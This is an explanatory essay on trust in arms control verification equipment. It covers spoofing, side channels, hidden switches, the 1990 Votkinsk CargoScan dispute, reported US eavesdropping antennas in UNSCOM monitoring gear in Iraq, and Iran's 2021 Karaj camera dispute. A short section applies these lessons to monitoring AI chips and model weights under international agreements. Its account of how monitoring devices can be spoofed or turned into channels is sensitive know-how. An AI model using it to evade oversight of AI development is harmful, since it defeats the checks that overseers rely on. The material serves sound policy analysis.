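# Security of arms control verification equipment and its lessons for monitoring AI agreements

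## What is verification equipment, and who has to trust it?

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may hold, and verification means checking that states keep to those limits. Verification equipment is the hardware used in this checking, such as radiation detectors, scanners, seals, cameras and data links. Much of it is installed in the inspected state, sometimes for years, and both that state and the inspectors have to trust it.

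Early US-Soviet agreements needed no verification equipment on the ground. The two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in 1972 relied on satellites and other intelligence that each side gathered from a distance (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 introduced on-site inspection. START I, the strategic arms treaty of 1991, had a 74-page inspection protocol that covered, among other things, monitoring around the perimeter of missile plants. The last such treaty between the United States and Russia has expired, and nothing has replaced it.

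The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, began using instruments earlier, probably because it inspects civilian plants, which hold fewer military secrets. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines its safeguards system as the legal instruments, technical measures and procedures it uses to verify that states do not use nuclear material or facilities for forbidden purposes, above all weapons. The agency promises "credible assurances" and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible.

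Every piece of verification equipment involves two parties, a host and an inspector. The host is the party whose site or items are under inspection. The inspector is the state or agency that checks compliance, which the technical literature often calls the "monitor" or "monitoring party". The IAEA is always the inspector, but in a two-sided treaty each state plays both roles in turn, as Brotz points out in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*. Each state must therefore accept as host whatever it demands as inspector.

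### What the equipment does

Portal equipment stands at a gate and checks what passes through. A scanner at a missile plant shows what is inside containers as they leave, while the IAEA's gate monitors detect radiation from nuclear material passing through an opening. Other radiation instruments examine one object at close range. A detector a few metres away can identify plutonium and highly enriched uranium by the gamma rays and neutrons that both give off.

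A seal joins the movable parts of a container or door, so that nobody can get in without opening the seal or breaking the container. It is a tamper-indicating device, meant to leave evidence of entry rather than prevent it. Passive seals, such as a numbered metal body on a wire loop, have no electronics, and inspectors use each one only once. Active seals use a battery-powered circuit to monitor the loop and log every opening. Cameras record what happens between inspectors' visits. Data links can send these records to the IAEA's offices, along with reports on whether the equipment is working properly.

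Inspectors need the equipment's help because they have so many sites to cover. The IAEA regularly sends out about 275 inspectors, and more than 1,300 facilities and other locations are under safeguards. By the agency's count, inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, or roughly a hundred each.

Seals and cameras maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved or changed an item between inspections. An inspector measures a drum of uranium once, seals it and points a camera at it. As long as the record is unbroken, inspectors have less need to measure the drum again. A broken seal does not prove theft, since a forklift can also break one, so the agency responds by verifying the material again.

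That remedy requires access. *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026), a CNN investigation published in Egypt Independent, reports that Iran accepted seals, cameras, sensors and daily inspections under the 2015 nuclear deal, then disabled monitoring cameras after the United States left the deal. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), an Associated Press story published in The New Indian Express, reports that the IAEA has been unable to verify the status of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium since the Israeli and US strikes of June 2025. If inspectors return, a seal applied before the strikes will not show where that uranium has been.

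Still, the agency knew that it had lost its view and could tell its member states. Equipment can also fail while appearing to work, which is much harder to deal with.

### Spying and spoofing

Verification equipment can be used to spy, by collecting or leaking more information than the two sides agreed to. It can also be spoofed, so that it reports compliance when there is none. The host fears spying, which would benefit the inspector, and the inspector fears spoofing, which would benefit the host, so each has reason to suspect that the other wants that failure.

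Equipment can leak information through a side channel, an unintended path such as timing, power use or radio emission, even if nobody has hidden a microphone in it. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) gives the example of an instrument that counts radiation until it has enough data for a verdict and then displays only that verdict. The count finishes sooner when the source is strong, so anyone who times it learns something about the object that the display was supposed to hide.

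To spoof a measurement, the host might use other radioactive material to imitate a warhead in front of an unaltered detector, change the data after the detector has recorded it, or alter the detector itself. Tolk describes a "hidden switch", a feature that lets the adversary make equipment give altered results in real use but behave correctly during tests, so ordinary performance testing will not find it.

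Ordinary security work assumes that the defender controls the building. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, point out that in treaty monitoring the host country, which may be cheating, controls the building, its contents, the fence and the guards. A worker who helps to hide a violation is usually being loyal to his or her country. They estimate that a state can put a million to a billion times more people and money into an attack than an individual or small group can. The estimate is rough, but it is hard to dispute that a state can commit far more of both. Johnston and Maerli therefore criticized the IAEA, as they knew it in 2003, for adopting seals from domestic US use with very minor changes and for leaving its own instruments unattended, under seal, inside the facilities it was inspecting.

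The inspector cannot make up for this by keeping the equipment's workings secret, because a host can insist on understanding and approving any hardware that comes into its nuclear facilities. Johnston and Maerli regard the host's concerns about safety, security and espionage as legitimate, but a host with something to hide can raise the same objections. In its recent letter to the IAEA, Iran stressed that nobody should disclose, misuse or exploit information about its nuclear programme, a request that a state could make whether or not it was complying.

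### Authentication, certification and the last pair of hands

The inspector uses authentication to become confident that the equipment and its data are genuine and unaltered. The host uses certification to become confident that the equipment is safe to operate in its facility and reveals nothing beyond what the two sides agreed.

Certification in arms control is the host's own judgement, not a neutral laboratory's, and the host's safety, physical security and information security staff all have a say in it. Authentication in computing often concerns only where a message came from, but in arms control it also covers the instrument, as Tolk (2015) explains in *Authentication in Arms Control*. The inspector wants to know that the hardware and software report accurately, and that the data came from that equipment, in the right time window, and were not changed later.

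Brotz reduces both processes to one test, which is whether the equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing else. Most of the difficulty is in the second part. Measuring a known sample can show that a device detects plutonium, but measuring more samples, however many, can't show that it lacks a transmitter or a switch triggered by a signal.

The host and the inspector mostly want the same things from the equipment. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) lists fourteen design principles, among them simplicity, modular construction and complete documentation. Only two matter to the host alone and two to the inspector alone. Neither side wants the other to install a "black box", a part that it cannot fully inspect and understand.

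The host and the inspector come into conflict over custody, because whoever last held a device alone could have altered it. Suppose the host builds an instrument, and the inspector takes it home, examines it for a month and is satisfied. The host now has to worry about what the inspector added during that month, so it asks to examine the instrument privately before it goes anywhere near a warhead. Once the host has done that, the inspector can no longer rely much on its own examination. MacArthur and colleagues expect both sides to insist on the last private inspection, which only one of them can have.

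Buying the instrument from a shop does not make it much easier to trust. Brotz argues that the parties should treat equipment as belonging to whoever last had sole control of it. If the host buys a commercial detector and keeps it until the inspector visits, the parties should therefore treat it as the host's.

Secrecy adds a second conflict. To authenticate a device thoroughly, the inspector would like to open it and read everything inside. But once the device has measured a warhead, its memory may hold the warhead's secrets, so the host will not let the inspector take it. Tolk notes that inspectors can send randomly chosen devices to a trusted laboratory, often for destructive testing, but only before those devices have measured a sensitive item. The usual response is an information barrier, which is technology and procedures that let an instrument measure a secret object but show only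 an agreed result. MacArthur and colleagues observe that a barrier good at protecting the host's secrets is equally good at keeping the inspector from the evidence that would confirm the host's declaration.

In practice, one side has usually gone first. The IAEA designs, builds and authenticates most of its own equipment, then gives the host a chance to certify it. With some American systems for measuring warhead material, the host went first, and the inspector's chance to authenticate the equipment was "often very constrained", according to MacArthur and colleagues. They also note that the host wants total confidence that nothing leaks, while the inspector settles for "appropriate" confidence that the result is true. A leak of design information cannot be undone, which partly explains the difference.

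MacArthur and colleagues think that two things offset the host's advantage: either side can veto a design, and a host that abuses its position will soon be the inspector on a return visit. The veto does give each side power during negotiations, but the prospect of a return visit doesn't help the IAEA, which has no facilities of its own for the host to inspect. Their argument also assumes that both parties are committed to the agreement, yet inspectors authenticate equipment largely because the host might not be.

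### A box with a green light

A host declares that a closed container holds at least an agreed mass of plutonium. It sets the container in front of a sealed box with a detector and a processor inside and one lamp on the outside. Under the agreement, the lamp turns green if the mass is above that threshold and red if it is not, and in this case it turns green.

Before that tells the inspector anything, the inspector has to believe that:

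- the agreed design really can measure plutonium through the container wall and compare the result with the threshold;
- this particular box follows the design, down to its chips and software, with no hidden switch;
- nobody has altered the box since the inspector last had good reason to trust it;
- the radiation came from plutonium in the container, and not from other material chosen to imitate it;
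- the lamp shows the result of this measurement, and not a stored or substituted one;
- the container is the one in the declaration, and will still be the same one next month, which is where continuity of knowledge comes in.

The host needs to believe other things before it allows the box into the room:

- the lamp gives away one fact, and the delay before it lights gives away nothing more;
- the box sends out no signal by radio, cable, light or sound;
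- it keeps no secret data once the power is off, and a breakdown does not expose any;
- nobody from the other side has had unsupervised access to it since certification;
- it is safe to run beside the item;
- it will turn green for a genuine item, since a false red could bring an accusation of cheating.

The chance of tampering limits how much an inspector can learn from a green light. Let *r* be the chance that a host that wanted to cheat has managed to rig the box. A cheating host then gets a green light with probability at least *r*, and an honest host gets one with probability at most 1. By Bayes' rule, a green light multiplies the odds that the host is honest by at most 1/*r*. If the inspector puts *r* at one half, a green light can at best double those odds. For it to multiply them by a hundred, the inspector has to get *r* down to one in a hundred. A better detector does not lower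 *r*, because the host can tamper with the electronics behind it.

Even a perfectly trustworthy instrument can show only that the container it checks is as the host declared, so it cannot rule out an undeclared container in another building. Brotz treats that as a question of completeness, which belongs to the whole verification system rather than to any one instrument.

The chips and software on the two lists are especially hard to check. An inspector can examine simple electronics by eye or with X-rays, but looking at a processor does not reveal what its program will do. In *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, Benz and Tolk (2018) write that research on satisfying both sides at once goes back about thirty years, but that doing so remains a challenge and is harder when the equipment is programmable.

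### The same problem in a data centre

Proposals for international agreements on AI would put a host and an inspector in much the same position, though AI papers tend to call them the prover and the verifier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes gathering AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could confirm that the chips are present and check what they are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests jointly monitored portals, with START's monitoring rules as a precedent, and inspectors' own cameras pointed at the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers devices that would record digital data or analog readings from the computing work itself. These devices would sit close to valuable secrets, including model weights, the numbers that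 make up a trained AI system, which a thief could copy. The prover would want to be sure that the devices cannot easily transmit to the verifier, and that the verifier cannot easily send a message to many of them at once, because such a channel could help with sabotage. The verifier would have to trust readings taken inside a building that the prover controls.

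## Why did a missile scanner cause a crisis at Votkinsk in 1990?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned Soviet and American ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 at a plant in Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains. The same plant still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile the treaty allowed. Missiles left the plant by rail, inside closed canisters, and American inspectors at the gate had to make sure that none was an SS-20. The United States brought in CargoScan, a giant X-ray machine, for this purpose. In March 1990 three missiles left without going through it, and the US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister.

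### Twenty centimetres

The SS-20 and SS-25 had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, but the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the inspections' US official history, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts, gives the length of the second stage as 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25. American officials worried that the Soviets might ship an SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister, and a reliable measurement of the second stage would show which missile was inside.

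Negotiators had little time to work out how to take that measurement. Ritter, one of the first American inspectors at Votkinsk, writes in *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right* (2022) that the Soviets disclosed the similarity in November 1987, weeks before the signing. By his account, American negotiators had earlier proposed stationing inspectors permanently at the plant's gate and around its fence, and the Soviets had found the idea so intrusive that they agreed to give up the SS-20 to avoid it. After the disclosure, both sides adopted the proposal to save the treaty. The official history credits Soviet negotiators with proposing the imaging devices. This may be compatible with Ritter's account, since the scanner was only one part of the scheme.

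The treaty's inspection protocol gave the inspectors the right to install "non-damaging image producing equipment" and to image any canister that the Soviets declared to hold a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20. They could also have canisters opened and look inside eight times a year. The protocol had no operating procedure for the imaging machine, but it let the host examine incoming equipment, to the satisfaction of both sides, for any function unconnected with the inspections. The United States therefore had a right to image canisters, and the Soviet Union had a right to keep out a machine that did more than the inspections required, but no written rule defined that limit.

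The negotiators left that to a separate memorandum. They hoped to finish it before the treaty took effect in June 1988 but did not sign it until 21 December 1989. Until their equipment arrived, the inspectors worked with tape measures from a shed outside the gate.

### What CargoScan could see

The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* set out how railcars would be inspected. Any railcar at least 14 metres long had to leave through the portal, and the Soviets had to give thirty minutes' notice and declare whether it held a missile of the relevant size. Infrared sensors measured the car as it passed. If the Soviets had declared a missile, the inspectors looked inside the car and measured the canister. The Soviets then closed the car and moved it to a spur line, where the inspectors attached it to a cable that pulled it past a fixed X-ray beam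 at 15 to 18 centimetres a second.

The inspectors could image only the cylindrical part of the second stage, which was 307 centimetres long, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. Within that section they saw only two strips, one along the top edge of the missile and one along the bottom. The images left out a band 139 centimetres high through the middle. The strips had to show the four points where the stage's curved ends met the edges of that band, so that the inspectors could judge the stage's length. One pixel covered about 7 millimetres, so the difference between the two missiles came to nearly thirty pixels.

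To enforce these limits, the Soviets put markers on the railcar to show where the beam should turn on and off, and gave the inspectors the data for setting the height of the detector array. They could shield the rest of the missile. They also fixed small radiation detectors to the side of the car, inside and outside the permitted zone, and both parties read them after each scan. If the beam had strayed, the inspectors had to erase the image while the Soviets watched, then scan again. The inspectors could not switch the machine on, even for a test, without telling the Soviets first. These restrictions depended mostly on people watching each other, whereas designers of warhead instruments later tried to build this kind of restriction into the device itself, as an information barrier.

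The memorandum left some things unsettled. The two sides had three months after installation to test two types of boundary detector. They still had to agree on "objective criteria" for judging whether the scanner was working properly, and on equipment for measuring the second stage in an opened canister. If the scanner broke down and the inspectors could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could usually leave without a scan. But the imaging rules had no similar provision for a new scanner, and no step at which both sides would declare it ready.

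### Nine days in March

Ritter writes that CargoScan should have been working by the end of 1988, but in the summer of 1989 the Americans were still testing it in the United States. According to the official history, the work remaining in June 1989 included getting Soviet approval of the equipment and operating procedures, which was required before scanning could begin. Most of the system was in place by mid-November. The X-ray source followed in January 1990, and US experts then tested the system and declared it ready.

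According to the official history, Soviet officials raised concerns in late February about magnetic tape storage, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each concern and cited the treaty and the memorandum as his authority to scan, but the Soviets disagreed.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The inspectors measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused because they had not yet agreed that CargoScan was operational. The two sides moved the car into a heated inspection building in the American compound, where the inspectors watched it constantly while officials in both capitals tried to resolve the dispute.

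On the evening of 9 March the Soviets announced that the car was leaving and others would follow without scans. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He asked them to open the canister under the separate right to look inside, and they did. Two more missile cars left the same day after only manual inspection.

Secretary of State James Baker then protested to Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do everything the memorandum allowed. By the end of March, the inspectors were scanning railcars.

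Each side could cite the memorandum. It allowed the inspectors to begin "installing and using" equipment once both sides had signed an inventory of what had arrived. However, if anyone established during testing or operation that a device could do something unconnected with the inspections, its use had to stop. The memorandum did not specify who would establish this, or how. The American declaration of readiness looks at least premature, because the Americans' own official history treats Soviet approval as the last step before scanning.

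### What the Soviets objected to

Of the three objections in the official history, the one about tape was probably about secrecy, because someone could carry away a tape with copies of the images. The memorandum required permanent storage of images at the portal, but its imaging rules did not name the medium. The objection about joint operations was procedural. The one about X-rays concerned safety, although a dispute over safety procedures is also partly procedural.

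People who served at Votkinsk put more weight on secrecy. Justin Lifflander (2015), a former inspector, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the Soviets worried the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and reveal details of its design. Ritter adds that the United States lacked the detailed blueprints and drawings that could have reassured the Soviets that it was not installing something to collect extra data. Without such documents, a host cannot complete certification and must either take the inspector's word or refuse.

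The arrangements for inspecting the American plant suggest that these concerns were ordinary. To reciprocate, the United States had opened Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile. Up to thirty Soviet inspectors could live nearby and monitor the plant around the clock. In the first year they checked large cargoes with a measuring tape and a fixed rod.

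The memorandum kept X-ray scanners out of Magna and let the Soviets look at and measure large missile stages directly. If either side cancelled this arrangement, the Soviets could install their own scanner, but first they would have to describe how it stored data, document its safety features and agree with the Americans on how to use it. These conditions match the three Soviet objections at Votkinsk almost exactly. The United States had secured them for itself about two months before the Soviets raised the same concerns with its inspectors.

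Some Soviet objections may still have been insincere. The Soviets opened only one canister, which appeared to hold an SS-25. The inspectors had only their manual checks for the other two missiles.

### How the recollections differ

The official history and the former inspectors' accounts match on the main events but differ more on who was to blame and who solved the problem.

In an earlier Truthdig article, *Arms Control, With a Heart*, Ritter writes that the American inspectors had "unilaterally declared CargoScan operational". He blames most of the earlier delay on the American side, which had failed to supply documents the treaty required, and on Sandia National Laboratories, which was late getting the machine ready. Lifflander blames the machine's complexity and the slow work of settling the treaty's details. The official history records the American declaration without criticism.

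They also disagree about what the Americans called the episode. Lifflander remembers them declaring a treaty "ambiguity", not a violation, while Ritter remembers the inspectors declaring violations. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, shows that the US government's March 1993 report listed the refusal to allow scanning among six Soviet violations of the treaty. Lifflander may be describing an early judgement that the US government later made more severe. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, considered none of the six militarily significant and attributed them mostly to Soviet sloppiness and disagreements over procedure.

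The official history credits the settlement to the visiting delegations, working with the people on site. Ritter gives most of the credit to the inspectors and their Soviet counterparts, and particularly credits John Sartorius, a junior Army officer who knew the treaty text well, with drafting the compromise. Ritter worked with these people and admired them, so it seems fair to give his account somewhat less weight, but nothing in the official history rules it out.

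The mood at the gate may have been calmer than accounts in Washington suggested. Lifflander rejects two Washington Post columnists' claim that Soviet guards drew pistols on the Americans. He recalls that the guards carried rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and put them on the floor while the inspectors threw a football around. The Soviet Defence Ministry, the factory's customer, was threatening fines for late delivery. The Soviets told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half-joking, whether they would contribute.

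All of these accounts are American. The official history's notes on the crisis cite Peterson's own record of events, a US government report on Soviet noncompliance and a State Department press release. Their descriptions of what the Soviets wanted are therefore second-hand, from people who were arguing with the Soviets at the time.

### Was it the machine or the agreement?

CargoScan's complexity explains much of the delay. Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty used the delay as evidence that verification did not work, which put the inspectors under pressure to start scanning. But it is hard to blame the technology for the dispute itself, since the machine was running within weeks of the settlement and kept every capability that the memorandum allowed. Volberding, Reiter and Khan (1995), in *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test*, describe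 a later X-ray system for cargo at the Port of Tacoma as a "direct descendant" of CargoScan.

The usual lesson would be that the two sides should have agreed how the scanner would operate before they agreed on a right to use it, and that is mostly right. But the memorandum took two years to negotiate after the signing, and if the governments had insisted on finishing it first, they might have had no treaty in December 1987. Ritter thinks the alternative to a hurried inspection scheme was to delay or cancel the treaty.

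Agreeing most of the procedures in advance wasn't enough either. By March 1990 the two sides had settled how fast the railcar would move and how many centimetres of missile the Americans could see, but not who would decide that the scanner was ready or what tests it had to pass first. The memorandum already specified the model numbers of the traffic lights, so a joint acceptance test signed by both sides would have been a small addition.

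The inspectors' right to open canisters limited the damage. Opening a canister required no electricity or software, and Peterson could request it when the scan was refused. Inspectors could open only eight a year, so this could not replace the scanner, but it let them check the missile at the centre of the dispute. Hafemeister attributes the greater length of START I (280 pages plus supporting documents) to the INF Treaty's procedural problems.

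## Has monitoring equipment been used to spy on the state it monitored?

Soviet officials at Votkinsk worried that an American scanner might collect more than the treaty allowed. In Iraq a few years later, American intelligence agents reportedly hid antennas in United Nations monitoring equipment to listen to the Iraqi army. This is probably true, although US spokesmen would not confirm it.

The equipment served the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created after the 1991 Gulf War to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme.

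### Equipment on loan

UNSCOM depended on governments for almost everything. In Buchanan and Krasno's *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001), UNSCOM spokesman Ewen Buchanan says that governments supplied and paid its professional staff, while the UN paid only support staff such as secretaries and travel clerks. Britain also provided computers, the United States laboratory equipment and Germany helicopter support.

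The first cameras came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. According to the laboratory's paper *The development of a monitoring system for use in Iraq* (1996), UNSCOM asked the US State Department in April 1993 for equipment to watch two rocket-motor test stands, and Livermore delivered it within two weeks. A second version, covering 25 facilities in all, entered service in June 1994, a month after it was requested. The paper acknowledges that the laboratory could not consider a wide range of international suppliers because of the hurry.

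Sandia National Laboratories' *Lessons from UNSCOM and IAEA regarding remote monitoring and air sampling* describes how radio links carried the images to UNSCOM's monitoring centre in Baghdad, where inspectors could see them in near-real time. The system also had tamper sensors, which might have caught an Iraqi interfering with a camera but would not have revealed a part that the installers had added.

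### The eavesdropping UNSCOM asked for

UNSCOM also arranged its own eavesdropping, separate from the hidden antennas. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected and described how Iraq was hiding its weapons. The security units that hid them also guarded Saddam. Scott Ritter, the former Votkinsk inspector, then working for UNSCOM, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners that inspectors could carry. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, approved the plan in 1996. Inspectors recorded the security units' coded radio traffic, and analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded it. This account comes from a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*.

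In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and replaced the scanners with automated devices that relayed signals to the National Security Agency (NSA). Time reported that US military intelligence agents entered Baghdad as members of UNSCOM to install the devices. American officials told the Post that they gave UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy everything relevant and kept the rest. UNSCOM could not check this, and at one point its officials were so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit NSA headquarters and inspect the raw material.

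The participants disagree about the takeover. Ritter told the Boston Globe that the Americans had "bullied their way in" (Lynch 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*). Butler denied that he had handed any such function to the United States. US officials said carrying the scanners had become too dangerous for inspectors. Accounts also differ on what happened to the devices. Lynch wrote in January 1999 that people believed the operation was still running, but Time's sources said departing UN staff had taken the devices out in their baggage in December 1998.

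Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration acknowledged installing equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio transmissions. The administration argued that UN resolutions called for such help, and that Iraq was to blame for using the same institutions to guard both the regime and its illicit weapons. Press reports said that the information had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998, though a senior intelligence official told Time that it had helped "only moderately".

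### The antennas in the camera system

On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American technicians had installed and operated the equipment that relayed UNSCOM's camera images to Baghdad, and had hidden antennas in it to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that, unlike with the radio monitoring Washington had confirmed, UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and they were meant to gather information unrelated to its search for banned weapons. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds, from the same Post report, that the technicians who installed the system were intelligence operatives. At least two others, lent by the US government to run the cameras, worked for the CIA.

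The Post cited unnamed US officials and documents. A White House spokesman, David Leavy, acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence and insisted that everything it did was to support UNSCOM. He would not comment on whether the United States had kept this from UNSCOM. Ekeus, Butler and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing of any such operation.

The accounts give different dates. Springer says the rigged equipment was installed in 1996, while Livermore's first cameras arrived in 1993. A CIA report, summarized in Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections*, dates the remote monitoring system to 1995 and lists 30 cameras at seven sites. These may be successive stages of one system, since CBS News says the agents got in when UNSCOM changed how it monitored distant sites. None of these accounts connects Livermore with the antennas.

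Buchanan, who worked for UNSCOM throughout the period, noted that no American official had dismissed the press allegations as nonsense, but said he did not know how much was true. Krasno, his interviewer, told him that her own book maintained there was no evidence of spying. That conclusion seems too strong, since the Post had documents and the White House declined to deny the central claim. Still, nobody in these accounts reports finding one of the antennas.

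If the Post was right, UNSCOM was also a victim. The supplier, which the usual picture of a host and an inspector leaves out, was a third party with its own interest in Iraq. Under Brotz's rule that equipment belongs to whoever last had sole control of it, the camera relays belonged to the United States. UNSCOM would have had to authenticate them to guard against the same government that was lending it technicians.

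### New rules for the inspectors

The press reports of spying came after the inspectors had left Iraq, so they did not cause the departure. Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying since 1991, but it stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the last inspectors left just before the December air strikes. The reports damaged UNSCOM in the Security Council, where it was already losing support. Russia wanted to abolish it, and France, according to RFE/RL, wanted inspections that did not rely on officials on loan from governments.

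The Council had already set up a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim to work out how monitoring could resume. Fourteen of its twenty members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels established*, conveyed its recommendations:

- the UN should employ more of the staff directly and limit its use of people whom governments provided free of charge;
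- monitoring equipment, down to its power units, should meet set specifications, and the UN should procure new technology independently;
- intelligence should flow only from governments to the inspectors, apart from dialogue to clarify it;
- nobody should use the monitoring system for purposes outside the Security Council's resolutions.

The panel's recommendation on equipment gave Iraq no role in examining it. The panel expected Iraq not to interfere with monitoring equipment and wanted inspectors to have the right to use any relevant technology. Iraq would therefore have had to rely on the UN to control its own suppliers, which the UN had apparently failed to do once already.

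In December 1999, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999) replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstained. The following April, the United Nations (2000) published UNMOVIC's organizational plan, which made most staff UN employees, who could not take instructions from any government. Experts paid by governments could serve only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval. Only the chairman and one office would receive intelligence from governments, and UNMOVIC's own technical division would install and maintain all its equipment.

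Rice (2000), in *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*, links the one-way rule to the spying allegations. But the rule on installation and maintenance matters more for the hidden antennas, because an antenna that transmits directly to its owner bypasses any rule about what inspectors may share. That rule still left a gap, since the technical division would continue to obtain equipment in cooperation with governments. Ekeus had acknowledged to Krasno that some information inspectors gathered might reach their governments. Buchanan thought this "impossible to police".

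Despite the better rules, Iraq was still refusing to admit the inspectors in April 2000, and that August the CIA reported that Iraq had dismantled the camera system.

### Four cameras at Karaj

Iran made a similar accusation in 2021, with much less evidence. The IAEA had four cameras at the Karaj workshop, which makes parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency's inspectors lost access in February, when Iran cut back their rights. Under a special arrangement, the cameras kept recording, and Iran was to hand over the recordings once the 2015 nuclear deal was restored.

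On 23 June an apparent sabotage attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the site. *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) gives the fullest chronology of what followed. Iran removed the cameras and did not let the agency examine them until 4 September, when inspectors found one camera's data storage unit missing. Iran suggested that a foreign power might have hacked the cameras to carry out the attack, and cited its continuing investigation as a reason to keep the agency out of the workshop.

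Iran restarted production at the workshop in August without waiting for the investigation. By mid-November it had made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Masterson cites. The IAEA later confirmed that Iran was enriching uranium with new centrifuges at its Fordow plant. When a reporter asked Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, whether these came from Karaj, he replied that "it would be a logical conclusion".

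The United States threatened to call a special meeting of the IAEA's board to censure Iran, and on 15 December Iran and the agency reached a deal. The IAEA (2021) announced that it would give Iran a sample camera and technical information for Iranian security and judicial officials to analyse on 19 December, with agency inspectors present. The agency would then install new cameras before the end of the month, and reportedly did so on schedule. Iran kept the recordings from the old cameras, and the agency still could not watch the new footage.

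Two days after the deal, Grossi showed journalists a camera of the same type. The Jerusalem Post reported that he pointed out the batteries and data storage, said the camera was not connected to any network, and demonstrated how physical tampering would leave a trace. "Cyberattack is not possible," he said. He called it absurd to suggest that the cameras had played a part in sabotage, and said it was very strange that a storage unit had disappeared. An Iranian official replied, in Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021), that the sabotage had destroyed the unit. He then complained that the IAEA had failed to prevent the attack, which is a different charge from the claim that its cameras had helped the attackers.

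Iraq's suspicion was probably right, at least about the camera relays, while neither Masterson nor Press TV reports any evidence for Iran's. Yet Iraq tolerated the cameras for years, and Iran kept them out of a working centrifuge plant for about six months, probably because Iran risked less by refusing. Richard Haass, a former adviser to President George H. W. Bush, says in Talbot's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that Saddam Hussein complied with UNSCOM only because he feared American-led military action. Iran faced possible censure, and it settled shortly before the American deadline.

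### What could have settled the dispute?

Grossi's demonstration could show how the cameras were meant to work. Because they had no network connection, an outsider would have had great difficulty breaking into one remotely. But the demonstration could not rule out that someone had added a transmitter to one of the four cameras at Karaj before the attack, which is roughly what the Post had described in Iraq. His statement that these cameras "cannot be violated by anybody" went further than his evidence. Iran's examination of a sample camera had the same limitation, because a clean camera supplied by the agency proves little about the ones already installed.

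The three surviving cameras would have been better evidence. Experts from both sides could have taken them apart and compared their components and software with a reference model. If they had found nothing suspicious, most outsiders would probably have believed the IAEA, since Iran had no obvious reason to remove evidence that supported its own claim. A hidden transmitter would have been harder to interpret, because Iran had sole custody of the cameras for more than two months and could have planted it.

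The missing storage unit bears mainly on whether Iran was hiding something. Its recording might have shown what the workshop was making before the attack, and perhaps the attack itself, but probably not whether anyone had hacked the camera. Fragments of the unit could have helped show whether an explosion destroyed it or someone removed it. The other cameras' recordings might also have shown what happened to it, but Iran held those too.

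Iran would also have needed to show how a compromised camera helped the attackers, for example with records of an unexplained radio signal from the workshop. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Iranian outlet Nournews announced in December that "judicial and security checks" on the cameras were complete. The statement quoted by the Post did not include the results.

Much of this evidence lost its value when Iran removed the cameras on its own. A prior agreement could have required both sides to seal damaged equipment in place and open it only together. Iran might have refused to leave a crime scene untouched, but that would have been a breach, which the agency could have reported within days.

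## How well have inspectors kept the secrets they collect?

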